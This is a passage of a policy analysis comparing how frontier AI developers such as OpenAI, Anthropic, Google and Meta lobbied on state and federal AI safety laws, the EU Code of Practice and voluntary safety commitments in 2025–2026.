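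OpenAI would preempt state laws that address the same risks as the federal framework, whereas Anthropic would preempt only laws that perform the same functions, such as testing models or licensing evaluators. For example, a state law might let victims of an AI-assisted biological attack sue a careless developer. OpenAI's wording could preempt that law, depending on how Congress wrote the clause, because the law addresses a frontier safety risk. Anthropic's wording would keep it, because Anthropic's framework says that federal law should not preempt state liability claims and that compliance should not bring immunity. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the framework, called for "surgical" preemption and for states to keep their powers over child safety and consumer protection.

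By these terms, Anthropic should have rejected the June draft. The draft went beyond frontier safety to cover training data and watermarks, and it had no clear way to stop a dangerous model. *Policy on the AI Exponential* did say that the government needed more power to block models than existing proposals in Congress would give it. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, came much closer to Anthropic's terms, with narrower preemption and a way to halt deployment.

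Anthropic repeated its case that month when it announced a donation to Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" because models were improving so fast, although it had been satisfied with a federal transparency standard a year earlier. It also called its framework the strongest proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker, but by December there were stronger bills in Congress.

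### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would have required developers to hire outside evaluators, but the evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them. Charlie Bullock predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

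Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

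The draft would have preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law, much as the original FRONTIER Act would have. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law.

Anthropic's June framework had allowed for part of this. It listed court enforcement among several possible safeguards against government overreach and suggested that lawmakers could start with a lighter approach. But it also called for published standards for evaluators and for rules that an agency could update. According to Hashim, the October draft had neither. Anthropic had said that only a regime matching its strongest measures could justify preemption, and its own bill did not match them.

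Hashim thought the bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment or automate AI research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary government power. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Bullock explains that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Mowshowitz concluded from the draft that Anthropic feared government rules on itself more than the government's inability to enforce rules on everyone. That would explain why it wanted a court to decide whether to block a model, but not why evaluators should certify themselves, since licensing auditors gives the government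 little power to single out one company.

The draft is also better evidence than the June framework of what Anthropic would settle for. A company that privately gives lawmakers a bill would like them to enact its wording, while a published framework is partly advertising. Although a company may reasonably start with a bill it thinks can pass, a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, was already before Congress.

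### Federal floors

The bills of late 2026 moved away from preemption. The Republican Celeste Maloy and the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

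All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model, much as OpenAI had proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also make developers liable when their models harmed third parties through actions nobody intended. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and rely on private evaluators.

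Other proposals are narrower or less advanced. In July, two House members introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). SB 1047 contained a similar requirement. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would override state laws. It would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge such decisions in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

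The White House has meanwhile acted without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in the autumn, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If the companies comply, a federal law requiring audits will cost them less than it would have in June, so their support for such a law will be weaker evidence that a mission motivates them.

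### Did OpenAI and Anthropic move closer together?

The table shows what each developer would have accepted in exchange for preemption.

| Developer and date | Federal standard | State laws it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Voluntary cooperation with federal testers | State AI laws in general |
| Google, March 2025 | A national framework for frontier models | State laws on frontier models |
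| Anthropic, June 2025 | Mandatory transparency | State disclosure rules |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Mandatory evaluations by CAISI; independent assessors | Laws on the same frontier safety risks |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tests, independent evaluation, revenue-based fines, power to block or deter releases | Only laws with the same functions; liability claims survive |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Self-certified evaluators; blocking only through a court | Frontier safety laws and the states' power to suspend a model |
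| Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Not established | Not established |

OpenAI and Anthropic moved closer in substance during 2026. OpenAI moved first, from a voluntary arrangement to mandatory evaluations, and stopped asking for relief from state laws ahead of a federal framework. Anthropic toughened its terms in June, which kept some distance between them, then relaxed them in October with a bill that would have made it hard to block models. By autumn, the companies' positions were much closer than their reputations suggested.

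OpenAI's conversion to a PBC explains this change no better than it explains the company's support for the Illinois audits. Politics is a likelier cause, since Obernolte went from supporting the moratorium in 2025 to writing audit requirements a year later, and the White House changed course over the same months.

Neither company has yet been subject to the federal terms it proposed, and Hashim and Irwin did not expect Congress to pass any of the proposals in 2026. A developer risks little by supporting a strict federal law that has no prospect of passing soon, and can even benefit if its support helps block state laws in the meantime. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audits is therefore better evidence of a change in its position than its federal agenda is, because the governor signed the Illinois bill within two months.

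### Slowing down, and the antitrust suit

During 2026, leaders of several frontier developers also publicly supported slowing the development of AI. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The defendants include both mission-bound and conventional developers, so public support for a slowdown does not distinguish the two groups.

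American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Similar public statements can be used as evidence of such an agreement, but they are not an agreement in themselves. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition. A developer that wants everyone to slow down therefore takes much less legal risk by asking Congress than by making a deal with its rivals.

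Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one. Both positions can be self-serving, because a waiver would let rivals discuss matters that antitrust law normally keeps them from discussing, and a company that says none is needed can still decline to coordinate. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

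It is unclear how much of a slowdown these leaders would accept. Hashim and Irwin quote an October interview in which Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. That view is compatible with a modest slowdown but not a very cautious one.

The SAFE AI Act would turn the idea into law. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would burden a developer far more than publishing a safety framework does, so support for this part of the bill would be much stronger evidence of a mission than any statement in favour of slowing down. Most of the bill's measures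 would take effect only after 18 months, so mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately.

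## Who signed the EU Code of Practice and other voluntary commitments

The European Union has passed a law on frontier AI, but Congress has not yet done so. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, including American companies. The Code of Practice explains in detail how they can meet those duties. Developers must follow the Act, but in the summer of 2025 they could choose whether to sign the Code.

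### How the Code works

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code after consulting more than 1,400 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters:

- Transparency: a standard form on which a developer documents its model.
- Copyright: practical ways to set up the policy on EU copyright law that the Act requires.
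- Safety and security: methods for managing "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced models.

The first two chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks, as SB 53 does, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

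The Code creates no legal duties beyond those in the Act. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether the company follows the Code. The law firm Bristows notes that the Commission may also count a signature in a company's favour when setting a fine. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses these benefits for any chapter it leaves out. It can also withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

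A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under the Act but must do more to show that it meets them. If Meta releases a model above the threshold, it has to test the model for systemic risks, as Anthropic does, but it can't cite the Code's safety chapter as proof that its tests are good enough. It must report its methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Refusing gives a company some freedom over its methods, but officials are still likely to judge those methods against the Code.

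### When the Commission could start to enforce the Act

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A later law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left the August 2026 date for general-purpose models unchanged.

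The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at the level it reported for the third quarter of 2026, 3 per cent of its annual turnover would be about $2 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

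The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the Code, for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

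### Who signed, and the reasons they gave

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it and had not changed its position by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

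The companies that signed the full Code differed in their enthusiasm. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported. OpenAI presented its decision alongside plans to expand in Europe and said Europe should now put more effort into building AI. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, and complained about departures from existing copyright law, slow approvals and the possible exposure of trade secrets. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said only that the company would probably sign after reading the documents. Mistral was among the first to commit, although a week earlier its chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone the Act's main duties by two years.

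Google and Anthropic both accepted all three chapters, though Google sounded reluctant in its statement and Anthropic sounded pleased.

xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025 with the words "xAI supports AI safety", according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It objected to the rest of the Code as harmful to innovation, and especially to the copyright provisions. By signing one chapter it gave up the Code's benefits on copyright and transparency, where it has to prove compliance in some other way. On catastrophic risk, though, xAI made the same commitment as Anthropic.

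Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code of Practice. He cited legal uncertainties and said the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The European Commission says the Code only helps companies meet duties they already have.

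Kaplan had a point, though he overstated it. The Code has to be more specific than the Act, and a company that signs can expect officials to measure it against that detail. A developer that thinks the Act permits a cheaper method therefore has some reason not to sign. But the Act still applies to Meta, which gave up the legal certainty that Kaplan said was missing when it refused to sign.

### Lobbying on the AI Act itself

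Several companies that signed the Code had earlier tried to weaken the AI Act, the law behind it. The first draft of the Act, in 2021, mostly regulated particular uses of AI, with strict duties for those it classed as high-risk. As general-purpose models improved, EU lawmakers considered regulating the companies that developed them as well. These companies wanted most of the responsibility to fall on businesses that turned a model into a product. Under that approach, for example, a software firm that used GPT-4 to build a tool for screening job applicants would have had to meet the strict rules, but OpenAI would not.

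In a paper to EU officials, which *TIME* published in June 2023, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI also pushed to delay transparency requirements and to limit liability for such models. Google DeepMind lobbied against a high-risk label for general-purpose models in 2022 and 2023, and Google wanted the duties to apply further down the supply chain. Vipra and Korinek describe Microsoft making a similar case. Meta opposed strict duties on general-purpose models and sought exemptions for open-source ones.

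OpenAI was under nonprofit control throughout this period, yet it asked the EU for much the same thing as Google and Microsoft did. In 2023 it also told American lawmakers that the government should license powerful models. The two requests don't strictly contradict each other, since licensing a few future models is different from labelling all current ones high-risk. But OpenAI asked for strict rules in Washington, where no bill was close to passing, and for lighter ones in Brussels, where a binding law was on its way. Its public support for regulation in 2023 was therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to an actual rule.

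Mistral lobbied the French government through Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who advised the company. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of the underlying models regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead of facing binding duties. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had lobbied its government on the same issue. The final Act still imposed binding duties on makers of general-purpose models, although it exempted open-source models from some of them unless the models posed systemic risks.

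The Future of Life Institute found no public record of lobbying on the Act by Anthropic or xAI. This means very little for xAI, because Musk founded it only in 2023, when the negotiations were nearly over. Anthropic existed throughout the negotiations, but it did not release its first commercial model until March 2023 and had much less at stake than Google or OpenAI. Journalists also had less reason to request its correspondence with officials. The missing record is consistent with the view that Anthropic was friendlier to regulation than its rivals, but also with Anthropic having lobbied quietly or not yet having started to lobby.

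### What a signature on the Code shows

A company that cared only about profit would have had good reason to sign the Code, because the Act binds it either way and signing makes compliance easier to prove. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had all worked against parts of the Act, but signed the Code once the Act was law. OpenAI soon also cited its signature as grounds for an exemption from California's rules.

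Legal form also does not explain who signed the EU Code of Practice. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole Code, but so did Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, which are conventional companies. Only the conventional companies differed among themselves, as xAI signed one chapter and Meta signed none.

Meta's business model explains its refusal better, but not completely. Open weights give Meta more reason to worry about detailed safety commitments, but Mistral signed even though it also releases open weights. As a French company that sells to European businesses and governments, Mistral probably had more to gain from the Commission's goodwill. Meta may also have found it easier to refuse because the Trump administration disliked the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the administration accused the Commission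 of forcing American companies to sign.

Meta's decision not to sign the Code is the most informative of the developers' decisions, because the companies that signed took on no comparable burden. Meta accepted extra paperwork and probably closer scrutiny to avoid endorsing the Code, which suggests that it disliked the contents and was not just bargaining.

How well each company keeps its commitments would be more informative than whether it signed. The European Commission treats a signature as a sign of "intent to adhere", and two companies that sign the same chapter can do very different amounts of work.

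Outsiders can't easily make that comparison in Europe, because companies give much of the relevant material to the AI Office in confidence. The Office may struggle to make it too. Its AI safety team had 38 people in July 2026, according to Soares. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and what its tests found.

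### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump published a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Six American companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them.

The companies that signed the accord promised to put internal controls on their frontier models, monitor whether the controls work, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

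No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it and a committee of about ten people to monitor the whole effort. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies decide what counts as adequate control, so a company with weak controls could pass an audit that only checked whether it followed them.

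Even so, a promise to this president may bind companies more than its wording suggests. The White House has since set a December deadline for hiring auditors, and the government had already used export controls on one of Anthropic's models, so a company that ignored the accord would be taking a risk.

That pressure makes the signatures poor evidence of what the companies wanted. Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House text for Meta, which had refused a voluntary text in Europe a year earlier. Meta evidently does not object to every safety commitment. The White House text was much vaguer than the European one, was not backed by a statute, and came from a government whose favour Meta needed.

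Dario Amodei sounded more worried than Trump at the event. He told reporters that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion. But he signed the same four promises as Zuckerberg and Musk. The promise of outside audits was not new for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both endorsed the Illinois audit law in May.

The promise of a board committee could have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of company, but a committee does not change directors' duties to shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit already had a safety committee, and the accord calls for something similar at Google and Meta.

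### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups that signed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral were among the signers, but Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, the United States and China did not sign. The declaration remains open to new signers.

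The companies promised to have ways to shut down their systems, allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak. That criticism is fair, because a company could postpone all these steps for years without clearly breaking its promises.

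The table shows how the developers responded to the three documents.

| Developer | Code of Practice, 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All chapters | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | All chapters | Signed | Signed |
| Google | All chapters | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | All chapters | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | All chapters | Did not sign | Did not sign |
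| Mistral | All chapters | Did not sign | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Did not sign |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers that signed all three documents in full. This is the strongest evidence from the signatures that mission-bound companies behave differently, but it is weak. Mistral signed both European texts, and the accord was an arrangement between the White House and American companies. Google differs from the mission-bound developers only in not signing one declaration, which had no deadlines, and its reasons for not signing are not known.

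OpenAI's record on shutdown mechanisms shows how much easier it is to sign a voluntary commitment than to accept a law. The company opposed SB 1047, which would have legally required shutdown mechanisms. In Paris it made a similar promise to six foreign governments, none of which can use the declaration to enforce the promise.

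## Lobbying through trade associations and registered lobbyists

Before California's legislature voted on SB 53, Google and Meta said almost nothing about it publicly, and OpenAI's letter to Newsom did not mention it. These companies' trade associations wrote long letters against it. A comparison that counts only what companies signed themselves misses much of the opposition to safety bills. But an association's letter can't be treated as the view of every member, because Anthropic joined some of the same groups.

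### Who belongs to which group

TechNet lobbies Congress and state governments for technology companies, and both mission-bound developers joined it. TechNet announced Anthropic as a member on 6 June 2024. OpenAI seems to have joined earlier, judging by the order of TechNet's *Member Announcements*. Senior executives of Google and Amazon sat on TechNet's Executive Council in 2025. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2024) recorded Meta as a member in January 2022.

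The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents Amazon, Google and Meta, according to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a survey of the developers' lobbying. The survey also links Meta to the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, and lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as members of Tech:NYC, New York's technology lobby. Members of Chamber of Progress include Google, Amazon, Apple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

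The Business Software Alliance (BSA) listed OpenAI and Microsoft as members in August 2025, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or Amazon (Business Software Alliance, 2025). Google, OpenAI and Nvidia belong to the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large Washington group. Anthropic quit ITI in September 2026, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026).

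The table sets these memberships beside the groups' positions. A dash means that no position is established.

| Group | Developers known to have joined | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta | Asked for a veto | Oppose unless amended | – | Supports |
| CCIA | Google, Amazon, Meta | Asked for a veto | Oppose unless amended | Opposed | Supports |
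| California Chamber of Commerce | Not established | Asked for a veto | Oppose unless amended | – | – |
| Chamber of Progress | Google, Amazon | Asked for a veto | Opposed | – | – |
| BSA | OpenAI, Microsoft | – | Opposed | – | Prefers one national law |
| Tech:NYC | Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | – | – | Opposed | – |
| AI Alliance | Meta | Raised concerns | – | Opposed | – |
| ITI | OpenAI, Google; Anthropic until September 2026 | – | – | – | Supports |

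### The letters against SB 1047

Trade groups started fighting SB 1047 months before most of the developers wrote about it. Chamber of Progress (2024) told a Senate committee on 11 March that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. In May, a coalition of organisations argued in a letter published by the trade group SIIA (2024) that AI safety should be handled at the federal level. OpenAI made that its main argument in August.

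The AI Alliance took a milder line that resembled Meta's, publicly raising concerns that included the burdens on open-source development.

Two coalitions then asked Newsom to veto the bill. On 28 August, before the Assembly had voted, eight organisations sent him a letter, announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the same request on 6 September on behalf of 14 groups, including TechNet, CCIA and the National Venture Capital Association.

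The September coalition complained that SB 1047 demanded "unrealistic guarantees". It compared a developer to an engine designer who had to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous product around the engine. The comparison was unfair because the final bill required reasonable care, which a designer can take even if somebody later misuses the engine. The coalition also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not eliminate the risk of misuse, but ordinary negligence law does not require anyone to eliminate risk.

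The coalition made a better argument about the bill's scope, writing that SB 1047 equated size with risk and would therefore leave cheaper, more efficient models unchecked. Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto. He may have reached that view independently, but the trade groups' argument was closer to his than either company's.

TechNet signed this request three months after announcing Anthropic as a member, so Anthropic was helping to fund a group that wanted to block the bill. Yet sixteen days before the request, Dario Amodei had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

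### The letters against SB 53

BSA sent its letter opposing SB 53 on 21 August 2025, ten days after OpenAI wrote to Newsom. It wanted a single national law and warned of conflict with international codes, much as OpenAI had. BSA also argued that published safety protocols could give bad actors a roadmap, and that mandatory audits were premature because auditors had no professional standards for AI. It objected that a company would have to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, even if the employee changed nothing.

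Wiener's amendments of 5 September met several of these objections, including those to audits and to reporting incidents that hurt nobody. Other groups had also objected, so the changes cannot be credited to BSA alone. BSA's example of a clerical error was reasonable, but it did not justify also exempting the deliberate theft of a model's weights.

TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the amendments but still registered "oppose unless amended". In a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted at length, they asked Wiener to:

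- base the bill on a model's risk instead of the developer's size;
- exclude models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified;
- reconsider the three-monthly summaries of risks from internal use, which they called unnecessary;
- rely on existing whistleblower law;
- give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

The correction period would have weakened the law considerably. If a developer had released a model without running a biological-weapons test it had promised in its framework, it could have avoided a fine by running the test within 60 days of the attorney general's objection, even though the public had already been using the model.

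The request about size is harder to judge. In 2024 the same three groups had warned Newsom that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups. A year later they complained that SB 53's main duties did not apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Newsom's own expert group had given them some support by cautioning against thresholds based on a company's size and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. But extending a fixed compliance cost to smaller companies would also have given the associations' largest members an advantage, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts, and would probably have made the bill harder to pass.

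### Meta and CCIA on SB 53

The committee's 11 September list of supporters and opponents of SB 53 does not include Meta, but it lists CCIA, which represents Meta, under "oppose unless amended".

One of CCIA's requests, an exclusion for modified models, would have been especially useful to Meta because it would have limited a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its open weights. The joint letter mentioned open-source models specifically. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it without the exclusion.

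Meta's praise for the bill may have been sincere, since a company can want a bill changed and still prefer it to no bill. But CCIA asked for concessions while legislators could still make them, and Meta praised the bill when only Newsom's decision remained. Someone who read only Meta's statement would think the company mildly supported the bill. CCIA's letter shows that an organisation working for Meta was seeking a weaker one. Because CCIA also represents Google and Amazon, the letter does not prove that Meta asked for the exclusion or approved the final wording.

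### The RAISE Act

CCIA, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance opposed New York's RAISE Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, the groups warned that the bill could conflict with federal policy and restrict AI development too broadly. The institute counts all three groups' opposition as Meta's. Meta's head of product, Naomi Gleit, was also on a 60-member board that Tech:NYC announced.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to belong to any of these three groups, so the groups' opposition to RAISE came from the conventional developers' side. This is modest evidence that lobbying differs by legal form, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have had no reason to join a New York business group or an alliance for open models, and Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised the bill himself.

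### The campaign for one national rulebook

CCIA, TechNet and INCOMPAS, a telecommunications association, supported federal preemption in 2025. According to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025*, so did lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Little other evidence is available on Microsoft, which said less in its own name.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue, which Wagener attributed to faster adoption of AI. Nearly 94 per cent of the benefit thus depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.

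The estimate is also a poor argument against frontier safety laws in particular. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and state laws that year covered subjects including deepfakes, privacy and automated hiring. SB 53 imposes duties on a handful of developers and imposes none on a hospital or shop that uses their models. Even if CCIA were right about state laws as a whole, Congress could leave SB 53 in place and keep most of the supposed savings.

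CCIA fought state bills one at a time while it waited for Congress to act. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, but he signed it.

By late 2026 the campaign was losing in Washington too. In July, Representative Lori Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the FRONTIER Act, and CCIA was not among them. On 19 November Trahan announced that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, was due to argue for a single national standard at a Washington conference on 1 December. A federal floor would leave his members with more rules than before the campaign began, because it would add federal duties without removing the state ones.

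### The Austin trip

ITI's campaign for preemption reached the congressional staff who work on AI bills. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit offshoot of ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Shaw (2026) found in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the guests included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the majority whip, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force.

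Under House rules, trips paid for by organisations that employ lobbyists can generally last only about a day, which may explain why an affiliated nonprofit sponsored this one. Such trips are legal, and they give companies hours of access to people who draft and negotiate legislation. Opposing public interest groups can rarely match that access.

Four days after the aides returned, Trahan and Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act draft. At 269 pages, the draft is too long to have been written in four days, so the trip cannot explain most of the text. The trip could have had more influence on what those aides did with the draft afterwards. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft and said ITI looked forward to working with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation".

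OpenAI and Anthropic were both members of ITI at the time, though it is unclear whether members' dues paid for the trip. Anthropic therefore belonged to a group campaigning for preemption when it set out its own strict conditions for preemption on 10 June, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*.

### Do members control what a group says?

Anthropic's experience shows that a member can disagree with its association's position. The Future of Life Institute counts Google as an opponent of SB 53 because TechNet opposed the bill. If Anthropic was still a TechNet member then, which is not established, the same rule would make Anthropic an opponent of a bill it had publicly endorsed. The institute did not apply the rule to OpenAI. Applying it only to conventional developers makes them look, without good reason, more hostile to regulation than mission-bound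 ones.

It makes more sense to let a company's own position override its association's, and to treat silence as consent when the company has real influence in the group. Google meets that test on SB 53. It said nothing in the bill's favour while TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress all opposed it, and Google's chief legal officer sat on TechNet's Executive Council that year. OpenAI's silence should be treated similarly. BSA named OpenAI as a member while opposing the bill, and the proposal in OpenAI's own letter to Newsom would have defeated the bill's main purpose. On SB 53, then, OpenAI is again closer to Google than to Anthropic in its trade-group lobbying.

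Members who dislike a group's position can also leave. In early September 2026 ITI wrote to the armed services committees in Congress, asking them to drop three bills from the annual defence bill. The bills would have let Congress review exports of advanced chips, made companies track their chips to stop smuggling, and pressed American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic supported all three and quit ITI over the letter. An ITI spokesperson then defended the letter as the "broad consensus position" of its membership. Given Anthropic's resignation, such a claim is weak evidence that an association's members agree.

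Anthropic stayed in ITI while ITI campaigned for preemption, but resigned over chip export controls. It may have hoped to influence ITI's position on preemption from the inside, or it may have cared more about export controls. A commercial motive is also possible, because export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

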